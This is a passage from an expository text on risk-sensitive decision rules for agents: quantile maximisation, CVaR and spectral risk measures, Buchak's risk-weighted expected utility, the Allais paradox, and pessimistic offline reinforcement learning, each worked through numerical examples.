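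| Number of choices | Sure action | Risky action, mean | Risky action, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 117 | 160 |
| 34 | 340 | 397 | 544 |
| 35 | 350 | 409 | 344 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,168 | 1,168 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 11,680 | 11,680 |

Over up to 34 choices, the agent is more likely than not to avoid any loss, so the median outcome includes none. At 35 choices the median outcome includes one loss, and by 100 the median and the mean are the same.

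Armstrong's own test case was the seat belt. Suppose each car journey carries a 1 in Ω chance of a death that a seat belt would prevent, where Ω is large, and buckling up is a trivial inconvenience. Someone who never wears a belt and makes fewer than Ω/2 journeys has less than a 50% chance of dying this way, so never wearing one gives the best median outcome. Armstrong called this result ridiculous but blamed it on considering seat belts in isolation. People also have to look before crossing the road, keep away from the edges of tall buildings and decide whether to smoke. If the risks from all these choices would add up to much more than a 50% chance of death, a median maximiser takes precautions in most of them.

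An agent that acts on a single quantile can still accept a large chance of catastrophe. Armstrong conceded that his agent would accept a 49.99999% chance of death. In the running example, if the loss is 2,000,000 and the agent has to fix the number of risky actions in advance, it takes the risky action in 34 of a thousand choices and so accepts a 49.7% chance of at least one catastrophic loss.

Armstrong proposed fixing this by including lesser harms. Light injuries are much more common than deaths, so an agent that keeps its chance of any injury below 50% has to keep its chance of death far lower. This works only if the precautions against light injuries also prevent deaths. One commenter pointed out that the agent is indifferent between a 49% chance of death and a 49% chance of light injury, if the other 51% of outcomes are the same. Once its outcome is in the bottom half, the agent has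 no reason to prevent further damage.

Other commenters gave more examples. A policy whose possible outcomes are one pony, two ponies and the conversion of the universe into paperclips might have a median of one pony. House insurance is worth nothing to a median maximiser, because losing the house is in the bottom half of outcomes with or without a payout. An agent that will never face another decision presses a button that kills it with probability 49% and otherwise pays $5. Armstrong replied that such isolated examples are easy to construct, and that the agent's decisions improve when one considers all the choices it is likely to face.

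The most damaging objection was that a median maximiser turns down Pascal's mugger for the wrong reason. Wearing a seat belt and paying the mugger both involve a small sacrifice now for a small chance of an enormous benefit. If the agent considers each decision alone, it refuses both, although only refusing the mugger is sensible. The critic added that if the median's main merit is that it approximates the mean, an agent might as well maximise the mean of a bounded utility function, which also resists the mugger. Armstrong answered that he wanted a rule that would still work for distributions that have no mean.

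Armstrong's convergence argument holds best for many independent stakes of similar size, and least well for a catastrophe that can happen only once and is far larger than every other stake. He acknowledged that a median maximiser might overlook rare events that we have good reason to think are terrible, and suggested adding hypothetical choices about them to the agent's decisions.

Armstrong proposed a compromise in a sequel, *Mean of quantiles* (2015). The agent averages the lower quartile, the median and the upper quartile, or more generally the n − 1 quantiles that divide the distribution into n equal parts. This average approaches the mean, if there is one, as n grows. Armstrong noted that the agent therefore pays Pascal's mugger when n is large.

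As with learned quantile estimates, the number of quantiles determines whether a rare disaster affects the average. With n = 20, the agent takes the risky action however large the loss is. With n = 50, the average is 11.59 if the loss is 200, and about −40,800 if it is 2,000,000. Another commenter, Lumifer, asked what would make one compromise between the median and the mean better than another. For a safe agent, the answer would have to include the smallest probability of disaster that it must not ignore, which Armstrong's proposal doesn't specify.

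### Whether people maximise quantiles

Real decision-makers use quantiles. Oil companies, for example, judge a well by the output it has a 90%, 50% or 10% chance of exceeding. *Do People Maximize Quantiles?* (de Castro, Galvao and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 61 students at the University of Arizona to find out how common this is among individuals.

Each student first made 242 choices between two lotteries. Lottery A paid $6 or $10. Lottery B paid $2 or $16 in half of the choices, and $2 or $24 in the other half. In each lottery, the probability of the lower prize ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and students faced every combination of these probabilities. Raising the top prize from $16 to $24 makes B more attractive to an agent that maximises expected utility, but does not change a quantile maximiser's choice.

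The researchers fitted the quantile model and expected utility to each student's choices. The average estimated quantile was 0.42, and about 80% of the students fell between 0.3 and 0.6. The estimated quantile did not change significantly when the top prize rose. Under a standard cutoff, the quantile model better predicted the choices of 19 students and expected utility those of 40, with two ties.

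In the second part, students picked a rule for a computer program to follow on their behalf, in eight rounds of 121 choices. Three rules each maximised an average, either of earnings, of their square root or of their square. The other three, the quantile rules, maximised the amount the student had at least a 25%, 50% or 75% chance of earning. Nineteen students picked a quantile rule in at least five rounds, and 29 picked an averaging rule that often. In the published version, de Castro and colleagues (2022) concluded that the quantile model outperforms expected utility for 32% to 55% of participants, depending on the measure.

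These results suggest that quantile maximisation is a natural way for many people to think about modest gambles. They offer little support for using it in a safe agent, because no student could lose money, the prizes were small, and the lowest probability above zero was 10%. The experiment also compared quantile maximisation with only one family of utility functions, and a more flexible family might have fitted better.

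### Choosing treatments by quantile

Recent work applies the rule to medicine and public policy. A treatment with the best average result can harm the patients who do worst, and a doctor or an official may care more about the lower tail, such as the survival times of the sickest patients or the earnings of the poorest workers. Manski and Mullahy (2025), in *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?*, propose judging health policies by a quantile of welfare across the population instead of its total. This requires people to rank states of health but not to say how much better one is than another. The quantile is taken over people rather than chance outcomes, but the rule has the same problem, because a planner who maximises the median person's welfare is indifferent to how far below the median the worst-off half fall.

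A doctor also has to learn from limited data which treatment has the better quantile. Guggenberger, Mehta and Pavlov (2023), in *Minimax regret treatment rules with finite samples*, study this problem for outcomes between 0 and 1. They define regret as the difference between the best quantile the doctor could have achieved and the quantile the doctor's decision rule achieves, and look for the rule with the smallest regret in the worst possible state of the world. This method is a common way to identify good rules for the mean. For a quantile, in two standard designs with both treated and untreated patients in the sample, every rule has a worst-case regret of 1, the largest possible, so by this criterion a doctor who studies the data does no better than one who ignores them.

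A small change in probabilities can make a quantile jump. Suppose a doctor is choosing between two treatments, each of which either works (outcome 1) or fails (outcome 0), and cares about the 5% quantile of the outcome. That quantile is 1 if the treatment fails less than 5% of the time and 0 otherwise. Now suppose the better treatment fails just under 5% of the time and the other always fails. No finite sample rules out picking the wrong one, and even a small chance of doing so pushes the overall failure rate past 5%, which drops the quantile from 1 to 0.

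When doctors already know the relevant quantile for untreated patients and test only the new treatment, the criterion does give an answer, but the answer doesn't depend on the data. They should never treat if the known quantile is above 1/2 and always treat if it is below. At exactly 1/2, every rule is again equally good. A doctor who can rule out some states of the world, or assign them probabilities, may get a more useful answer. An agent with little data and no such knowledge can't use this worst-case method to identify which action has the better quantile.

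## Weighting the bad outcomes more heavily

An agent that acts on the 5% quantile ignores how bad the outcomes below it are. It could instead average many points of the return distribution and give the low ones extra weight. Financial mathematicians developed averages of this kind to work out how much capital a bank should hold against losses. Lara Buchak defends a very similar formula as a theory of rational choice.

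### Diversification and the coherence axioms

Banks commonly measure the risk of an investment by value at risk, a quantile of its losses. Suppose an investment gains 2 with probability 96% and loses 100 with probability 4%. The 5% quantile of its return is 2, so this measure shows no loss. If an investor splits the same money between two such investments that succeed or fail independently, the chance of losing the full 100 falls from 4% to 0.16%. But the chance that at least one investment fails is 7.84%, so the 5% quantile drops from 2 to −49, and diversifying makes the investment riskier by this measure.

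*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) proposes four properties that a sensible risk measure should have, and calls measures with all four coherent. It defines the risk of a position as the capital someone must add to make it acceptable.

- Monotonicity: a position that never pays less than another needs no more capital.
- Cash invariance: adding a sure amount to a position lowers the capital it needs by that amount.
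- Positive homogeneity: doubling a position doubles the capital it needs, and likewise for any other positive multiple.
- Subadditivity: two positions held together need no more capital than the two held separately.

Value at risk fails only subadditivity. An agent can rank actions with any of these measures by preferring the action that needs the least capital.

Positive homogeneity is the most doubtful of the four. If a gamble is acceptable under a coherent measure, so is the same gamble with every gain and loss a million times larger. Föllmer and Weber (2015) call this questionable from a financial point of view in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*. They prefer the wider class of convex risk measures, which still never penalise diversification but may require more capital relative to size for larger positions.

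The exponential utility function in the discussion of the mean yields a measure of this wider kind. Under that function, the risky action was as good as a sure return of −29.5, so the action needs 29.5 of capital. Föllmer and Weber credit Bruno de Finetti with the result that, apart from the plain mean, only exponential utility gives sure equivalents that satisfy cash invariance. With other cautious utility functions, the agent's attitude to a gamble depends on how much it already has.

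### Conditional value at risk

The best-known coherent measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall. CVaR at level α is the mean return over the worst fraction α of outcomes, or equivalently the average of all the quantiles up to level α:

CVaR(α) = (1/α) ∫₀^α q(u) du

(In finance the sign is usually reversed, so that a larger number means a larger loss.) For the risky action, the worst 5% of outcomes consists of the 2% in which it loses 200 and another 3% in which it returns 16. The CVaR at 5% is therefore

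(0.02 × (−200) + 0.03 × 16) / 0.05 = −70.4

The sure action has a CVaR of 10 and the long shot has one of 0, so the agent takes the sure action. If the loss grew from 200 to 2,000,000, the CVaR of the risky action would fall to about −800,000, while its 5% quantile would stay at 16. Diversifying also raises CVaR, from −79.6 for the single investment to −50.6 for the pair.

The same calculation works at any level α of at least 0.02. The tail then contains the whole 2% chance of loss, and the rest of it returns 16:

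CVaR(α) = (0.02 × (−200) + (α − 0.02) × 16) / α = 16 − 4.32/α

CVaR exceeds 10 only when α is above 0.72, so a designer who wants the agent to take the risky action would have to average over nearly three quarters of the distribution. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary mean, 11.68.

Föllmer and Weber note that, among convex risk measures that depend only on the distribution, CVaR is the least demanding one that always requires at least as much capital as value at risk at the same level. In that sense, it adds no more caution than is needed to replace the quantile with a convex measure.

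CVaR has weaknesses too. CFA Institute's *Are Spectral Risk Measures Respectable Enough* (2014) points out that CVaR ignores everything outside the tail and is risk-neutral within it. At the 5% level, the long shot would still be worth 0 if its prize were 90 million. The agent is also indifferent between the risky action and one that loses exactly 70.4 in the worst 5% of cases, even though the risky action can lose 200. The designer also has to choose α without guidance from the axioms.

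CVaR is also harder to learn than a quantile. An agent can learn a mean or a quantile by minimising a suitable penalty for errors, and statisticians call such quantities elicitable. Results that Föllmer and Weber survey imply that CVaR is not elicitable, so no penalty of this kind has CVaR as its minimiser. An agent can instead approximate CVaR by averaging its lowest learned quantiles, though these can be the hardest to estimate.

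Expectiles are the only coherent measures that an agent can learn by minimizing a single penalty. The penalty is the squared error, with errors on one side weighted more heavily than errors on the other. If overestimates are weighted nineteen times as heavily as underestimates, the expectile of the risky action is about −44, while its 5% quantile is 16.

### The worst mean within reach

CVaR has a second definition that makes no mention of tails. Suppose an adversary may change the probabilities of the outcomes, but may not multiply any of them by more than 1/α. CVaR at level α is the lowest mean that the adversary can produce. At 5%, the limit is a factor of 20. The adversary raises the probability of losing 200 from 2% to 40%, which leaves 60% for the return of 16:

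0.4 × (−200) + 0.6 × 16 = −70.4

If the original probability of the loss were 0.1%, the adversary could raise it only to 2%, and the CVaR would be 11.68, the mean of the risky action in the running example. An agent that acts on CVaR at 5% therefore treats a rare disaster as twenty times as likely as it is.

Under mild technical conditions, every coherent risk measure can be defined as the worst mean over some set of probability distributions, and different sets give different measures. The calculation is the same whether the distributions are rival models that the agent cannot decide between or deliberate exaggerations of a risk that it knows precisely.

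### Choosing the weights

CVaR gives every quantile below level α the same weight and every quantile above it none. A spectral risk measure replaces this sharp cut-off with a weight function φ:

V = ∫₀¹ φ(u) q(u) du

Here q(u) is the quantile at level u. *Risk Aversion and Coherent Risk Measures* (Acerbi, 2001) identifies the weight functions that make the measure coherent. The weights must be nonnegative and average 1, and a lower quantile must never get less weight than a higher one. A single quantile breaks the last condition because it puts all the weight on one level and none on the levels below it.

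Föllmer and Weber describe spectral measures as mixtures of CVaRs at different levels. A designer could, for example, average the mean with CVaR at 5%. The lowest 5% of quantiles then have a weight of 10.5 and the rest have a weight of 0.5, so the agent still cares about gains outside the tail. Under this mixture, the risky action is worth −29.36 and the long shot is worth 4.5. A CVaR share of about 2% is enough to make the agent switch to the sure action.

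If one action's CVaR is at least as high as another's at every level, every spectral measure ranks it at least as high, and so does every risk-averse expected utility maximiser. The sure action's CVaR is 10 at every level and the long shot's never exceeds 9, so no agent of either type takes the long shot. The CVaR ranking of the sure and risky actions reverses at α = 0.72, so the choice between them depends on the weights.

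### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak's theory starts from utilities instead of amounts of money. Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, builds up the value of a gamble from its worst outcome. The agent is certain of getting at least that much. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function of the probability of getting at least that improvement. With utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on in order from worst to best, the risk-weighted expected utility (REU) is

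REU = u₁ + r(P(at least u₂)) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(P(at least u₃)) × (u₃ − u₂) + …

The risk function r turns a probability into a weight. It rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

Buchak's example is a gamble that pays $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4 and $4 with probability 1/4. Suppose each dollar is worth one unit of utility. The agent is sure of $1, has a 1/2 chance of at least $1 more, and has a 1/4 chance of a further $2. The expected utility is 1 + 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 = 2. With r(p) = p², the weights 1/2 and 1/4 become 1/4 and 1/16, and the REU is 1.375.

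If the returns in the running example are utilities and r(p) is still p², the sure action is worth 10. The risky action yields at least −200 and has a 98% chance of yielding 216 more, so it is worth −200 + 0.98² × 216 = 7.45. The long shot is worth 0 + 0.1² × 90 = 0.9. An agent with this risk function therefore takes the sure action.

With this choice of r, the measure is equivalent to one that Föllmer and Weber discuss, the mean of the worse of two independent draws. Two draws from the risky action both succeed with probability 0.9604, so the mean of the worse one is 0.9604 × 16 + 0.0396 × (−200), which is again 7.45.

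Some risk functions make an agent seek risk. The blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality* gives r(p) = √p as an example. This function exaggerates the chance of each improvement, so an agent that uses it favors gambles with a small chance of a large gain.

| Action | Mean | CVaR at 5% | Half mean, half CVaR | REU, r(p) = p² | REU, r(p) = √p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure action | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
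| Risky action | 11.68 | −70.4 | −29.36 | 7.45 | 13.83 |
| Long shot | 9 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.9 | 28.46 |
| Highest | Risky | Sure | Sure | Sure | Long shot |

### How the two formulas fit together

REU adds up improvements, and a spectral measure adds up quantiles. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, works mainly with a version of Buchak's formula that weights the outcomes directly. For a smooth risk function with slope r′, it becomes

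REU = ∫₀¹ r′(1 − u) q(u) du

where q(u) is now the quantile of utility. The weight on the quantile at level u is thus the slope of r at 1 − u. For r(p) = p², the slope is 2p and the weight is 2(1 − u). The lowest quantiles count almost double, the median has its normal weight, and the highest quantiles count for almost nothing.

Buchak calls an agent risk-averse when r is convex, meaning that its slope increases with p. The weights then fall as u rises, which is Acerbi's condition, so a convex risk function gives a spectral measure of utility. The remaining difference is that Buchak's agent can have a curved utility function, which lets a designer set the value of outcomes and the attitude to risk separately.

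CVaR corresponds to a risk function r that stays at 0 until p reaches 1 − α, then climbs in a straight line to 1. A single quantile at level τ corresponds to a jump from 0 to 1 near p = 1 − τ. Buchak's theory excludes both, because it requires r to be continuous and to rise everywhere. Requiring r to rise everywhere ensures that improving any possible outcome makes a gamble better. An agent that acts on CVaR at 5% ignores improvements confined to the best 95% of outcomes.

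Easwaran shows how an agent can give one point of the distribution absolute priority and still count every improvement. The weight at that point is infinite, and the weights elsewhere are finite but positive. If that point is the worst outcome, the agent compares worst cases first and considers other outcomes only when the worst cases are equal. A similar weighting function gives the median the same priority. The agent is therefore no longer indifferent between an action and one that dominates it, a problem that troubled Manski in the case of quantiles. But the agent is no more sensible than before when the worst cases differ slightly, because even the smallest difference there still outweighs everything else.

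### How rare a disaster each rule tolerates

The safety of these rules depends largely on how they treat small probabilities of large losses. Suppose one action returns 10 for certain, and another returns 16 unless a disaster happens. The table gives the probability of disaster below which each agent takes the second action. The last row uses the utility function 1 − exp(−x/50).

| Rule | Loss of 200 | Loss of 2,000,000 |
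|---|---|---|
| 5% quantile | 1 in 20 | 1 in 20 |
| Mean | 1 in 36 | 1 in 333,000 |
| REU, r(p) = p² | 1 in 72 | 1 in 667,000 |
| CVaR at 5% | 1 in 720 | 1 in 6.7 million |
| REU, r(p) = 1 − √(1 − p) | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 111 billion |
| Mean of exponential utility | 1 in 580 | less than 1 in 10¹⁷⁰⁰⁰ |

A risk function's slope near p = 1 determines how much weight it gives a rare disaster. That slope is 2 for r(p) = p², so the agent is only about twice as strict as one that acts on the mean. CVaR at 5% is twenty times as strict, however large the loss. The function 1 − √(1 − p), which corresponds to another measure that Föllmer and Weber list, grows infinitely steep near 1. It treats a probability of one in a million as if it were one in a thousand, and exaggerates smaller probabilities even more. Exponential utility reaches its extreme figure by making the larger loss vastly worse instead.

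These rules only partly protect against Pascal's mugging, because they make an agent less responsive to promised rewards but more responsive to threats. An agent that acts on CVaR at 5% refuses the stranger's offer, however large the promised reward. But suppose the stranger instead demands 5 units and threatens a vast loss, with a one-in-a-trillion chance of carrying out the threat. The same agent hands over the 5 units if the threatened loss exceeds 250 billion, whereas an agent that acts on the mean refuses unless the loss exceeds 5 trillion.

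### The Allais choices and a third part of rationality

Buchak sets out to show that a rational agent may follow a formula that favours caution, which is harder than writing one down. Buchak compares two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin flip for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob values every dollar equally but would rather guarantee himself $50 than risk ending up with nothing. Expected utility theory can explain these preferences only if the second $50 adds less utility than the first, which is true for Alice but not for Bob.

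One could answer that utility is just whatever number makes sense of an agent's choices, so the theory makes no claim about what Bob feels. But some common preferences fit no utility function at all. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised two choices that show this. The first is between these gambles:

- L1: a 10% chance of $5 million, otherwise nothing.
- L2: an 11% chance of $1 million, otherwise nothing.

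The second is between these:

- L3: an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
- L4: $1 million for certain.

Most people choose L1 and L4. In the first choice, both gambles will probably pay nothing, so the larger prize seems worth a one-percentage-point lower chance of winning. In the second, giving up that percentage point means trading a guaranteed prize for a gamble that might pay nothing.

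With the utility of nothing set to 0, preferring L1 to L2 requires 0.1 × u($5m) > 0.11 × u($1m). Preferring L4 to L3 requires u($1m) > 0.89 × u($1m) + 0.1 × u($5m), which rearranges to 0.11 × u($1m) > 0.1 × u($5m). The two conditions contradict each other, so no agent that maximises expected utility can make both choices.

An REU maximiser can prefer both L1 to L2 and L4 to L3. Let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2, with r(p) = p². L1 is then worth 0.1² × 2 = 0.02 and L2 is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121, while L3 is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 1 = 0.9901 and L4 is worth 1. Raising the probability of a prize from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021 to its weight, while raising it from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199. With this risk function, the agent has both preferences only if the utility of $5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99 times that of $1 million. If utility were proportional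 to money, the ratio would be 5 and the agent would choose L3 over L4.

Buchak concludes that expected utility theory leaves out a component of rational choice. An agent has to decide what it wants (its utility function) and how likely each action is to bring that about (its probabilities). It must also decide how much of a secure minimum to give up for a chance of something better. The risk function measures this third attitude, which Buchak describes as "how an agent structures the realization of his aims". Under expected utility theory, every rational agent has to make this trade-off in the same way, by averaging.

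One of Buchak's axioms is meant to answer the objection from defenders of the mean that giving a loss extra weight amounts to overestimating its probability. Suppose an agent with r(p) = p² can attach a prize either to the risky action failing or to it succeeding. It attaches the prize to success, whatever the rest of the gamble looks like. Comparisons of this kind show that the agent assigns failure a probability of 2%, whether failure is good or bad for it. A pessimist in the ordinary sense would change its estimate depending on which event it hoped for.

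Buchak adds an analogy with the distribution of wealth. An agent might give up $20 if a coin lands tails to gain $10 if it lands heads, but only when heads is the worse result. Similarly, someone might approve of taking $20 from a rich person to give $10 to a poor one, but disapprove of the reverse. In both cases, an extra $10 has the same value wherever it goes, but its place in the whole arrangement matters.

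Another argument concerns the size of the stakes. Buchak cites a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin about an agent that turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, whatever its wealth. If the agent maximises expected utility and its utility function never curves upwards, it must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any amount, however large. Hardly anyone is that cautious. An agent with r(p) = p² and utility proportional to money also rejects the small bet, but accepts the large one once the possible gain exceeds $3,000.

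For Forethought's proposal, however, the behaviour that Rabin finds absurd is an advantage, because the proposal needs an AI that prefers a modest wage to a gamble for the universe. An AI with r(p) = p² and no ceiling on its utility would value a 50% chance of the universe at a quarter of the universe, so a risk function alone doesn't make such an AI willing to settle for a modest wage.

### The sure-thing principle and redescription

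The main objection to REU is that it violates the sure-thing principle. Under this principle, if two actions have the same results when some event happens, the choice between them should depend only on their results when it doesn't. A review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews calls these violations a root cause of the theory's alleged inconsistency.

To see the violation in the Allais choices, suppose a ticket decides the result. On 89% of tickets, L3 and L4 both pay $1 million. On the other 11%, L4 pays $1 million, while L3 pays $5 million with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. An agent with the utilities above and r(p) = p² values L3 there at (10/11)² × 2 = 1.65, compared with 1 for L4. So the agent would want L3 if it learned that the ticket was among the 11%, and wouldn't care if it learned that the ticket was among the 89%, yet it chooses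 L4 before learning either.

Buchak replies that the principle assumes what is in dispute. L4 guarantees $1 million, but this is a property of the whole gamble and disappears when one considers the 11% alone. REU still satisfies weaker principles, such as never choosing an action that is worse in every state of the world. Buchak accepts these as requirements of rationality and argues that none of them implies the sure-thing principle. This defence is reasonable for an agent that makes one decision and learns nothing on the way, but weaker for an agent that will get the information and can then change its mind.

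Another response keeps expected utility by describing the outcomes differently. Someone who wins nothing in L3 has passed up a guaranteed $1 million, and may feel much worse than someone who wins nothing in L1. If these are different outcomes with different utilities, the contradiction disappears. If $1 million has utility 1 and $5 million has utility 2, the agent prefers L4 only if winning nothing in L3 has a utility below −9. If $5 million has a utility of only 1.2, a utility just below −1 is enough.

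This explanation suits people who expect to feel regret. Buchak rejects it as a general account, with good reason. People may want the guarantee without expecting any special disappointment if they miss it. And if a theorist can invent a new outcome whenever a choice conflicts with expected utility, the theory no longer rules anything out. The designer of an artificial agent decides what its returns include, and could add a penalty for missing a guaranteed reward. But that penalty would have to depend on the alternatives in each decision, which is more awkward than using a risk function.

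### Bundles of bets and finely described outcomes

How much an REU maximiser values a bet depends on what else it holds. Suppose an agent with r(p) = p² can bet on a fair coin landing heads, gaining 110 if right and losing 100 if wrong. The bet is worth −100 + 0.25 × 210 = −47.5, so the agent turns it down. It would turn down the matching bet on tails for the same reason, but it would accept the two bets together because they guarantee a gain of 10.

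Buchak discusses the opposite case, in which a risk-seeking agent accepts two bets that together guarantee a loss. The reply is that a bet on tails is a different gamble for someone who already holds a bet on heads. An agent that considers the two bets together sees that they guarantee a gain and accepts them. But the agent must then evaluate everything it faces together, which leads to a more serious difficulty.

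The philosophers Johanna Thoma and Jonathan Weisberg raised it in *Risk Writ Large* (2017). A prize of $1 million is not a final outcome, because how much good it does depends on the winner's later health, relationships and luck. Replacing all these possibilities with their average doesn't change an expected utility maximiser's decision, but it can change an REU maximiser's, because averaging removes some of the risk that REU is sensitive to. REU should therefore apply to complete descriptions of how things turn out, but the examples that make it attractive use simple prizes. When Thoma and Weisberg filled in the details in one natural way, Buchak's model became risk-seeking in the Allais choices.

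The caution can vanish once later luck is included. As a simplified case, suppose the utilities are still 0, 1 and 2, but later luck raises or lowers each of them by 2 with equal probability. With r(p) = p², L4 is now worth 0 and L3 is worth 0.04, so the agent chooses L3. L4 was attractive because the million dollars was certain, but later luck makes the final outcome uncertain whichever option the agent chooses. The agent still prefers L1 to L2, so it no longer makes the typical Allais choices.

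A defender of REU could choose a more cautious risk function, such as r(p) = p⁵, which restores the typical choices here. But an agent with that function values an even chance of 100 or nothing at about 3, which is a lot of caution to assume to explain a common preference. The defender could instead treat the money as the final outcome, but would then need to argue why the description should stop there.

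The same difficulty affects the design of a safe agent. Suppose that unrelated events add a normally distributed amount, with a standard deviation of 1,000, to the return of whichever action the agent takes. An agent with r(p) = p² now prefers the risky action to the sure one by about 1.4, almost the full 1.68 by which its mean is higher. The chance of losing 200 is unchanged, but it barely affects the overall distribution. A designer who wants the agent to be cautious about this loss has to exclude the unrelated events from the return distribution. The agent then judges gambles separately and will sometimes turn down packages of them that guarantee a gain.

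### Mixtures and a rival theory

Christopher Bottomley and Timothy Luke Williamson make a different criticism of REU in *Rational Risk-Aversion* (2024). They defend a principle called betweenness, which implies that an agent indifferent between two options should not mind letting a coin decide between them. With r(p) = p², an agent values a coin flip for 100 or nothing at 25, the same as a sure 25. If a second coin decides which of these two options it gets, the agent ends up with nothing a quarter of the time, 25 half of the time and 100 a quarter of the time. The REU of this mixture is 0.75² × 25 + 0.25² × 75 = 18.75, so the agent would rather have either option than let the coin decide, which violates betweenness.

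It is odd for the mixture to be worth less than both options, because its chance of reaching any given amount lies between theirs. Buchak's defender can say that the mixture lacks the guarantee that made the sure 25 attractive, but the original coin flip lacks it too and has a larger chance of giving nothing. Under CVaR, a random choice between two equally good options can also look worse than either one, and this property prevents an agent from learning CVaR with a single penalty.

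Bottomley and Williamson also object that a risk function is the same for small change and for millions of dollars. Their alternative is weighted-linear utility theory, an existing model that they reinterpret as a theory of rational choice. It attaches a weight w to each outcome itself instead of to its rank in the gamble:

V = Σ P(o) w(o) u(o) / Σ P(o) w(o)

In the running example, suppose the loss of 200 has weight w and all other returns have weight 1. The risky action is then worth (15.68 − 4w) / (0.98 + 0.02w), and the agent prefers the sure action once w exceeds 1.4. A designer could give a loss of 2,000,000 a much larger weight and leave small losses at 1. With the utilities used above, the theory also permits the Allais choices if winning nothing has more than ten times the weight of the other prizes.

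A learning agent could learn V directly from returns, without first estimating a set of quantiles. This is possible because V is the estimate that minimises the average squared error when each squared error is multiplied by the weight of its outcome.

The drawback is that improving an outcome can lower a gamble's value. An even chance of 0 or 100, with a weight of 1 on both, is worth 50. If the better outcome rises to 110 but its weight falls to 0.5, the gamble is worth only 36.7. The designer has to make sure that the weights fall slowly enough to prevent this. REU needs no such check, because any rising risk function makes a gamble more valuable whenever one of its outcomes improves.

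## Pessimism when learning from fixed data

The rules discussed so far take the return distribution as given, but some estimates of it rest on far less data than others. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset, such as hospital records or logs of human driving, and cannot try an action to check an estimate. Many researchers therefore make offline learners pessimistic by lowering the estimated mean return of actions with little data. The agent still chooses the action with the highest adjusted mean, so this pessimism accounts for uncertainty about the mean but not for how much returns vary by chance.

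### The optimiser's curse

An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate tends to pick one it has overestimated. Suppose 100 actions all have a true mean return of 0, and the agent has four returns from each, with a standard deviation of 1. Each sample mean is right on average, but the highest of the 100 will be about 1.25. With 10 actions, it would be about 0.77. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006.

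*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) traces the problem to a spurious correlation. The agent's choice and the errors in its estimates come from the same data, so the agent is more likely to choose an action whose value it overestimates. Uneven data makes this worse, because an action tried once has a much noisier sample mean than one tried 100 times.

An agent that can experiment will usually correct an overestimate of an action's value by trying the action, but an offline learner cannot. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that optimism, the standard strategy for agents that can explore, is counterproductive offline because it leads to policies that confidently choose actions with little support in the data.

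*Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which even a large dataset doesn't help an agent that picks the action with the highest average reward in the data. The best action always gives a reward of 1/2. Every other action gives 1 with probability 1/4 and 0 otherwise. If the dataset has thousands of trials of the best action and one trial each of ten others, there is a 94% chance that at least one of the ten gave 1. The agent then picks such an action and earns 1/4 on average instead of 1/2. Rashidinejad and colleagues proved that, for any dataset size of 500 or more trials, there are problems with rewards between 0 and 1 in which the best action supplies about nine tenths of the data and the agent still earns nearly 0.3 less on average than it would from the best action.

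### Adjusting an estimate for lack of data

A simple remedy is to shift each sample mean by an amount that depends on the number of trials, n:

index = sample mean + c/√n

The agent picks the action with the highest index. The square root appears because the typical error of a sample mean shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. A negative c makes the agent pessimistic, a positive c makes it optimistic, and c = 0 makes the index equal to the sample mean. Suppose the agent must choose among three actions. X has a sample mean of 0.9 from 4 trials, Y has 0.7 from 100 trials, and Z has 0.6 from a single trial.

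| Action | Sample mean | Trials | c = −1 | c = 0 | c = +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Y | 0.7 | 100 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Z | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Choice | | | Y | X | Z |

The pessimist picks Y, the neutral learner picks X, and the optimist picks Z. The agent picks Y if c is below −0.5, X if c is between −0.5 and 0.6, and Z if c is above 0.6. If all three actions had the same number of trials, the adjustment would be the same for each, and the agent would pick X whatever the value of c.

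A designer can choose c to meet a confidence level. If the noise in the returns has a standard deviation of about 1 and no heavy tails, setting c to −√(2 log(k/δ)) ensures that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all k actions have true means above their indices. With three actions and 95% confidence, c is about −2.9 and the agent again picks Y.

### One good policy in the data

Most agents make a sequence of decisions, so an overestimate at one step can spread to earlier ones. The pessimistic value iteration algorithm of Jin and colleagues deals with this by working backwards from the last step:

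1. For each state and action, estimate the immediate reward plus the value of the state that follows.
2. Subtract a penalty Γ, which is larger where there is less data.
3. If the result is negative or higher than the remaining steps could possibly pay, move it to the nearest possible value.
4. In each state, choose the action with the highest result and record that result as the value of the state.
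5. Move one step earlier and repeat.

Suppose in some state one action has an estimated value of 0.9 with a penalty of 0.7, and another has 0.6 with a penalty of 0.1. The algorithm chooses the second action and values the state at 0.5. A neutral learner would value the state at 0.9 and so would be drawn to every earlier action that leads there.

The guarantee requires Γ to be at least as large as the estimation error for every state and action, with high probability. For a single decision, the chosen action's true value is then at least its lowered estimate. The agent chooses the action with the highest lowered estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the best action's, which is at most 2Γ below the best action's true value. The agent therefore loses at most twice the penalty on the best action, however noisy the other estimates are. Over many steps, the loss is at most twice the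 total penalty that the best policy would incur on average.

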